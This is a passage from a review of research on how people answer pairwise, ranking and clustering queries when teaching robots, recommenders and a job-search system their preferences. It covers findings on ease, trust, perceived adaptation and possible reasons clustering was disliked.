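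Checco and Demartini's rankings contained no predictions either. They summarised what people had said about ten paintings, and could do that well without predicting whether someone would like an eleventh. Participants also did not say which method they would rather use. Some might have preferred giving ten quick ratings, even if the resulting ranking was worse.

Bıyık and colleagues did test predictions based on participants' answers. For both the simulated car and the robot that tosses objects, they computed two new movements, the best according to the answers to information-gain queries and the best according to the answers to volume-removal queries. The 15 participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the first matched their preferences better than the second. They significantly favoured the information-gain movement in both tasks (p < 0.05), so the queries that people had found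 easier also led to behaviour they liked better.

Participants gave this rating by agreeing or disagreeing with the statement that "trajectory A" was the better match. If A was always the information-gain movement, as the description suggests, people's tendency to agree with statements could explain part of the result. The comparison also does not measure whether either movement was good.

### Options that visibly improve

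People can also judge a system by whether its suggestions get better. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, varied this while keeping the query format the same. Participants always ranked three robot movements, and the study compared three ways of choosing them:

- Information gain chose movements that differed clearly, but later sets were no better on average than earlier ones.
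- CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, drew new movements from around those that the person had ranked highly. The options improved but could become hard to tell apart.
- CMA-ES-IG drew candidates in the same way, then used information gain to pick three that differed clearly.

In simulations with eight features, all three methods learned the simulated users' preferences about equally well, scoring between 0.83 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is best. The quality of the movements they showed while learning was about 0 for information gain, 0.69 for CMA-ES and 0.75 for CMA-ES-IG. Someone who judged the methods by these movements would therefore have thought that information gain was learning nothing.

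In the user study, 14 participants taught a robot arm how to hand them objects and a social robot how to express emotions, spending five minutes with each of the three methods on each robot. After each session, they rated four statements about ease of use and four about adaptation, such as whether the robot had become more competent because of them. They then ranked the methods.

| Average | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
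|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Final ranking (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG did significantly better than both alternatives on adaptation and in the final ranking. On ease of use, its lead was significant only over CMA-ES. The differences in adaptation were fairly small, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but those in the final ranking were large, at 1.3 and 1.8. This may be partly because ranking makes people separate methods they rated almost alike.

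Information gain had a slightly higher average than CMA-ES for ease but a lower average in the final ranking. People may therefore care about visible progress as well as ease when they choose a tool, but the gaps are small and Dennler and colleagues report no test comparing these two methods. They also did not measure trust. A robot can change visibly and still learn the wrong thing, so people may notice that it is adapting without being willing to rely on it.

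### Trust under different queries

No published study appears to compare trust under pairwise, ranking and clustering queries, whether in recommenders, decision support or AI assistants. The closest is Chen and colleagues' magazine-cover study, which did not include clustering. They measured trust as confidence in the decision, rated on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 3.50 for full ranking, 3.83 for pairwise queries, 4.00 for top-three ranking and 4.50 for sliders.

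The sliders' lead over each of the other methods was significant, but the researchers again report no test of pairwise queries against full ranking. Those two methods differ by only a third of a point, which could easily be chance, especially as the analysis used only participants' second sessions. The four methods come in the same order for trust as for expressiveness and mental effort. People may trust a result more when they have been able to say more, or their general impression of each method may have influenced all their answers.

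The slider method also showed people promising options just outside the limits they had set, to reassure them that they had not missed anything better. When the researchers removed this feature, a behavioural measure of confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.62 (p = 0.04). The higher trust may therefore have come from seeing these extra options, which a designer could also add to pairwise or ranking queries.

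The behavioural measure has a weakness, however, because a high score can mean that the search was slow. The measure divides the number of the round in which a good enough picture first appeared by the total number of rounds, on the theory that confident people stop soon after finding one. Someone who finds a good picture in round 8 and stops in round 9 scores 0.89, while someone who finds one in round 1 and stops in round 2 scores 0.50, although both continued for one extra round.

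In a recommender study, Loepp and colleagues found higher trust after choices between sets of films than after ratings, but they did not test ranking. Trust may depend more on the quality of the suggestions than on the questions. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a music experiment in which people used systems that were 80%, 50% or 20% accurate and rated their trust every ten trials. Their ratings reflected the system's accuracy from the first ten trials and then stayed fairly stable. A query format that produces good suggestions early could therefore earn lasting trust, whatever people think of the questions.

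The same experiment suggests that trust can change the preferences a system is meant to learn. A prediction that a person would dislike a song lowered their rating more if they trusted the system. Someone who says that a system understood them may therefore have partly adopted its predictions. To check for this, researchers could ask for people's preferences before showing them any predictions.

Giving a system feedback can also reduce trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested this with a simulated system that detected objects in images. People who gave it feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved in response.

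Six years later, the same team looked for the cause in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They first had some people correct the boxes around objects, while others only said whether the system's answer was right. Those who corrected boxes trusted the system less. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Everyone thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

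The team then used the same design with a system that identified the topic of a text. People adjusted a list of the words most relevant to the topic, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. This time, detailed feedback did not reduce trust, and everyone thought the system became more accurate, although again its accuracy never changed. The researchers had expected people to feel less like they were correcting errors and more like they were bringing the system closer to their own view. That could plausibly explain the different result, but images and texts also differ in other ways. Questions about jobs or films are more like the text task because they have no objectively correct answer.

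### Why pairwise queries might make people feel understood

People in the 2018 job search most often felt understood when they answered pairwise queries. No study has established why, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

More rounds gave people more chances to see an improvement, but this effect is probably small. If offers arrive in random order, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Someone who sees 16 offers can then expect about 2.4 new favourites after the first offer, compared with 1.9 for someone who sees ten. The job search selected offers by expected improvement, which should produce new favourites more often than random choice, but they would still become rarer as the search went on.

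The improvement may also have been easier to see in the pairwise format, where people increasingly saw two good jobs side by side. In the ranking format, the two poor offers from the start stayed at the bottom of the list. Dennler and colleagues provide some indirect support for this idea, since their participants noticed more adaptation when the movements they saw got better and were still easy to tell apart. But those participants ranked a new set each time, while the job search ranking used one growing list.

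More rounds alone are not enough to make people trust a system. The people who taught Habibian and colleagues' robot to stack dishes answered twelve pairwise queries chosen only for information gain, and still did not trust it to work on its own. The job search may have avoided this problem because expected improvement favours offers with a high estimated utility, so the new offers showed people some of what the system had learned. If so, choosing pairwise queries by information gain might remove their advantage in making people feel understood.

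People may also have felt understood simply because they kept answering questions about their preferences. In the text experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people thought a system had improved when it had not. An experiment could test this explanation by including a version of each format that ignores the answers and shows a fixed sequence of offers. Every format would need the same number of rounds, and the researchers would have to ask about understanding, improvement and trust separately. If people felt just as well understood by the versions that ignored their answers, feeling understood would be poor evidence that a system had learned their preferences.

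## Why sorting into groups was disliked

Zintgraf and colleagues asked participants in the job search to rank the three formats but not to give reasons, and no published study appears to have established why clustering came last. At least five explanations are plausible:

- People had to decide for themselves where good jobs ended and bad ones began.
- That boundary moved as new offers arrived.
- The groups hid differences that people cared about.
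- Naming the best job and sorting the rest were two tasks in one.
- The screen made it awkward to move offers between groups.

Participants complained slightly less often about the effort of clustering than about the effort of ranking, so they may have disliked clustering because it was unsatisfying or irritating rather than because it was especially hard.

### Sorting by similarity

Most research on sorting concerns similarity. In free sorting, people group items that seem alike, making as many groups as they want. The usual alternative is to have people rate the similarity of every possible pair of items. Unlike the answer to a pairwise query, such a rating is an absolute judgment about the pair.

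*Comparison of Methods for Collecting and Modeling Dissimilarity Data* (Giordano, Guastavino and colleagues, 2011) compared these methods with a third, hierarchical sorting, in which people repeatedly merged the two most similar sounds or groups until only two groups remained. Each of the 120 participants used one method on one set of 20 sounds, either recognisable sounds made by living things or artificial tones.

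| Average time in minutes | Rating all 190 pairs | Hierarchical sorting | Free sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable sounds | 33.1 | 25.7 | 14.7 |
| Artificial tones | 21.2 | 17.4 | 17.2 |

Free sorting was faster mainly because people listened less. People who rated pairs of the recognisable sounds spent 18.8 minutes listening, while those who sorted them spent 4.8 minutes, a difference that accounts for about three quarters of the time saved. However, the sorted data were less reliable and reflected the features of the sounds less accurately. In *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, Verheyen, White and Storms (2020) also found that placing similar pictures close together on a screen was faster than rating every pair, but that people agreed less with one another.

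These comparisons measured time and data quality, so they provide little evidence about whether people like sorting. Giordano and colleagues note that other researchers had called hierarchical sorting more demanding than free sorting without clear supporting data. Large sets are hard to sort. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes sorting 161 motives as difficult and puts the time at around 45 minutes, though rating every pair would have meant 12,880 judgements.

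Judging similarity also differs from judging preference. If Ana sorted her five original offers by similarity, she might put B with E, because both pay well and allow little work from home, and A with C, because both allow a lot. Her two favorites, A and B, would then be in different groups. Similarity groups have no order, so she would not have to call any offer bad or name a best one. Free sorting shows that people can handle groups quickly, but it leaves out the parts of clustering that may have bothered people in 2018.

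### Sorting by preference with paper cards

A closer comparison comes from software development, where teams decide which features to build first. In *Pair-wise comparisons versus planning game partitioning*, Karlsson, Thelin and colleagues (2007) asked 15 doctoral students and a professor to prioritise mobile phone features, such as games and a calendar, once by value and once by price. Each participant used both methods, in counterbalanced order.

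In the planning game, participants sorted cards into three piles. When they were judging value, the piles were "necessary", "adds to the value" and "unnecessary". They then ordered the cards within each pile and stacked the piles to make a single list. In the other method, they compared every pair of features on paper and marked how much more valuable or expensive one was. In a second experiment, 30 master's students used the planning game and a computer program that needed about 32 pairs for 16 features instead of 120.

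| | Planning game | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, 8 features | 8.1 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Every pair, 16 features | 12.0 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Pairs selected by software, 16 features | 11.3 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| People who found it easier, first experiment | 12 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| People who found it easier, second experiment | 10 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Participants in the first experiment clearly preferred sorting (p = 0.002), but a printing error may have exaggerated the preference. The "more than" and "less than" signs on the comparison sheets were reversed, which caused some confusion until the researchers explained the error. In the second experiment, comparing pairs selected by software was significantly faster than sorting, and the difference in ease could have been chance (p = 0.24). Sorting therefore seemed easier than comparing every pair on paper, but not clearly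 easier or harder than comparing pairs selected by software. The number of pairs alone probably does not explain these different results, because seven of the eight people with only 8 features, and therefore 28 pairs per list, also found sorting easier.

Participants described the planning game as "fast and easy" and "intuitive", and said it gave a good overview. Its differences from the 2018 clustering format could explain why they liked it. The piles had meaningful labels, all the cards were available from the start, and participants could order the cards within a pile and move physical cards by hand. The experiments show that people don't always dislike sorting by preference, but not which of these differences mattered.

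### Deciding what counts as good

Ana can work out from her utility function that A is better than B, but not how many points make an offer good. She has to invent that standard to answer a clustering query. If this is why people disliked clustering, they should still dislike it when they can see every option at once, and like it more when someone gives them a clear standard, such as "good means that you would go to the interview".

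Assigning things to classes is sometimes easy. Participants in the 2021 study found it easy to give a single landing or caption a thumbs up or down. People may also rely more on categories when they are tired. *The Effects of Fatigue on Judgments of Interproduct Similarity* (Johnson, Lehmann and Horne, 1990) found that people relied increasingly on category membership as a similarity task went on. However, those participants were judging how alike products were, not which ones were good.

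The success of ready-made groups of films and robot movements suggests that forming groups and judging them are different tasks. Someone choosing between two sets of films does not have to decide where one set ends. But neither this evidence nor the thumbs result comes from a controlled test of the explanation. The 2021 study did not ask anyone to sort a whole set, and the studies of ready-made groups did not compare them with groups that people had formed themselves.

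Q-sorting, a method for studying opinions, removes part of the decision by fixing the size of each group. In *Types of menopausal experiences and perceptions of menopause-related health care* (2026), participants read 34 statements and first sorted them into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". They then placed them in a grid from −4 to +4, with room for exactly two statements at each end and six in the middle. The positions are relative, and *Is the coastal future green, grey or hybrid?*, which used a similar grid, points out that a negative position does not necessarily mean the person disagrees with the statement. Researchers can let people choose the group sizes, but no participant in that study insisted on it.

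This is weak evidence that people accept fixed groups, since they may just have followed the instructions. Fixed sizes can also complicate the task. *What are the priorities of consumers and carers regarding measurement for evaluation* tested a Q-sort with an advisory group of people with experience of mental healthcare. The group felt that placing items directly in the grid was needlessly complex and drew attention towards completing the task "correctly". The researchers replaced it with simpler steps, in which participants picked the ten most important and the ten least important of 30 items, then the top three and bottom three from those lists.

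Both studies that used a grid began with a rough sort into three groups, much like the 2018 task. Researchers evidently consider that step easy enough to prepare people for a harder one, so having to draw a boundary seems unlikely to be the whole reason people disliked clustering.

### When a new offer moves the boundary

A boundary that Ana has already drawn can become wrong when a better offer arrives. Suppose she has six new offers, J to O, with utilities of 56, 54, 50, 47, 44 and 42. She calls an offer good if it is within eight points of the best one. She ranks them J, K, L, M, N, O, and clusters them with J as the best, K and L as good, and M, N and O as bad.

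A seventh offer, P, arrives with a utility of 60. In the ranking, Ana only has to put P above J. In the clustering, P becomes the best offer, so J has to join the good group. Her standard for a good offer also rises from 48 to 52, so L moves from good to bad, even though Ana values it as much as before.

| Seventh offer | Earlier offers to move in the ranking | Earlier offers to move in the clustering |
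|---|---|---|
| Utility of 45 | None | None |
| Utility of 60, with good fixed at 48 or more | None | J |
| Utility of 60, with good meaning within eight points of the best | None | J and L |
| Utility of 70, with good meaning within eight points of the best | None | J, K and L |

In the last row, the good group is left empty. All 15 pairwise preferences among the first six offers are the same in every row, so the ranking never needs revision. Clustering can still be less work when the new offer is ordinary. To place an offer worth 45, Ana only has to see that it is worse than J and below her standard, whereas ranking it means finding its exact place between M and N.

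The system can infer from Ana's revision that she prefers K to L. Before P arrived, K and L were in the same group, so their order was unknown. Now K is in the good group and L is in the bad one. But giving this useful answer may feel to Ana like correcting a mistake.

The 2018 experiment was likely to cause such revisions, because every session opened with two poor offers. The better of the two would have started as the best job and probably had to move as soon as a decent offer arrived. But the format forced few moves, because someone who sees ten offers can expect only a few new favourites. The moving boundary could explain much of the dislike only if people also felt they had to keep rechecking their good group.

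Research on similarity describes related problems. *Inverse MDS* warns that if people define their groups while sorting, the first items may strongly influence the definitions, and that the meaning of a pile may gradually change if people judge it by the item on top. Verheyen and colleagues note that people who see only two items at a time may not discover the full range of items until they have judged several pairs, so their first ratings may be unrepresentative. Some researchers therefore show people the whole set first.

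If the moving boundary was the cause, the same remedy, showing people all ten offers before they start, should make them like clustering more. The most dissatisfied people should also be those who moved the most offers. Zintgraf and colleagues logged people's answers but do not report how often anyone moved an earlier offer. The planning game gave people all the cards at once and most found it easy, which fits this explanation. The thumbs result also fits, because participants in the 2021 study never had to correct an earlier answer, even if their standards had changed.

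### Differences hidden inside a group

With ten offers, a ranking puts all 45 pairs in order. A clustering with one best offer, four good ones and five bad ones leaves 16 pairs unordered, six among the good offers and ten among the bad. Ana might care a lot about the difference between 54 and 50 and resent having to give both offers the same label.

If people disliked clustering because it left the offers in each group unordered, letting them order those offers, as the planning game did, should help. However, the pairwise format is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because people preferred it to clustering even though nine pairwise queries leave up to 36 of the 45 pairs unordered. The difference may be that pairwise queries only leave some comparisons unasked, while putting offers in the same group seems to imply that they are equally good.

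People sometimes want to say that two options are equal. Ou and colleagues found that participants who could not give ties in a ranking answered "I don't know" more often. Clustering allows ties, but people can break them only by moving an offer to another group or marking it as the best.

The priority groups method keeps every difference between items, but it was still unpopular. People sort items into high, medium and low priority, then split each group into three again until every item stands alone. In a 1998 evaluation that Karlsson and colleagues describe, three people judged six methods for ease of use, reliability and tolerance of errors, and ranked priority groups last. A discussion among three people is weak evidence, and the repeated splitting could be tedious in itself. But the result suggests that people would still dislike sorting that kept these differences if it took too many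 steps.

### Naming the best job and sorting the rest

People had to compare offers to name the best job and apply a standard to divide the rest into good and bad, so they had to switch between two kinds of judgement. If people disliked clustering because it combined the two, they should like it more when they make each judgement in a separate step, or when they don't have to name a best job.

Two-part questions can work well. In *An empirical test of six stated importance measures*, Chrzan and Golovashkina (2006) asked 1,284 restaurant customers how important ten items were, such as the taste of the food and a prompt greeting. Each person used two of six methods. One method was a short Q-sort, in which people chose the most important item, then the next two, then the least important item, then the two next least important. Chosen items disappeared from the screen, and the remaining four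 formed the middle group.

Another method was best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling. People answered ten questions, picking the most and least important of four items in each. Every item appeared four times.

| | Rating each item | Q-sort | Best-worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 38 seconds | 75 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Correlation with actual satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

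For the second row, the researchers multiplied the importance of each item by the person's rating of a restaurant on that item, and used the total to predict how satisfied the person was overall. The Q-sort did almost as well as best-worst choice in less than half the time. Its group sizes of one, two, four, two and one leave only eight of the 45 pairs unordered, half as many as in the clustering example.

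People therefore sorted ten items quickly and informatively even though they had to name a single best one first. But in the Q-sort they made one small decision at a time, had all ten items available from the start, and never had to change an earlier answer. Chrzan and Golovashkina also did not report how difficult or enjoyable people found the methods. They inferred that ratings were easy from how quickly people gave them, but speed does not show whether people would choose a method again. In 2018, participants answered clustering and ranking queries about equally fast but liked one much more than the other.

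Best-worst choice asks for two judgements in every question, and the evidence on how people react is mixed. It was the slowest method in Fink's leisure app, but more people finished it than finished the pairwise task, so asking for two judgements at once is evidently not enough to make people quit.

In the 2018 format, having to pick a single best job may have caused more trouble by forcing people to move offers they had already sorted than by adding a decision. In Ana's example, J has to move even if her standard stays the same, because only one offer can be best. If she only had to sort offers into good and bad, she could put P in the good group and leave J where it was.

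### Moving offers on the screen

People may also have disliked how clustering worked on the screen. Zintgraf and colleagues built a web interface but do not describe how people moved an offer from one group to another. If every move took several actions, or if an offer was hard to find again, people could have blamed clustering itself for a problem with the interface.

Other researchers have chosen their methods with the difficulties of sorting in mind. In *Convergence in the Bilingual Lexicon*, participants sorted pictures of 192 objects. The researchers printed the pictures and spread them over a U-shaped surface because they thought participants would not get a good overview on a computer. *Audio-Tokens*, which describes software for judging sounds in a web browser, argues that arranging sounds by similarity can be very demanding because people have to compare each sound with all the others.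 Its simpler alternative plays three sounds and asks people to click on the odd one out. Both papers are explaining design choices here rather than reporting measurements of what participants experienced.

A poor overview is a less likely cause in the job search, where people had only about ten offers to keep in view. Ranking also required people to put each new offer in the right place, yet it was the most popular format. The interface can therefore explain why clustering was less popular only if moving offers was more awkward in that format or people had to do it more often. Ana's example shows why they might have had to move offers more often, so the effect of the interface is hard to separate from that of the moving boundary.

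The two explanations could be tested with a version that moved the old best job into the good group automatically and let people move any other job with one click. Clustering should become much more popular if the controls were the problem. The change would help little if people disliked reconsidering jobs they had already judged, because they would still have to decide whether L was a good offer after seeing P.
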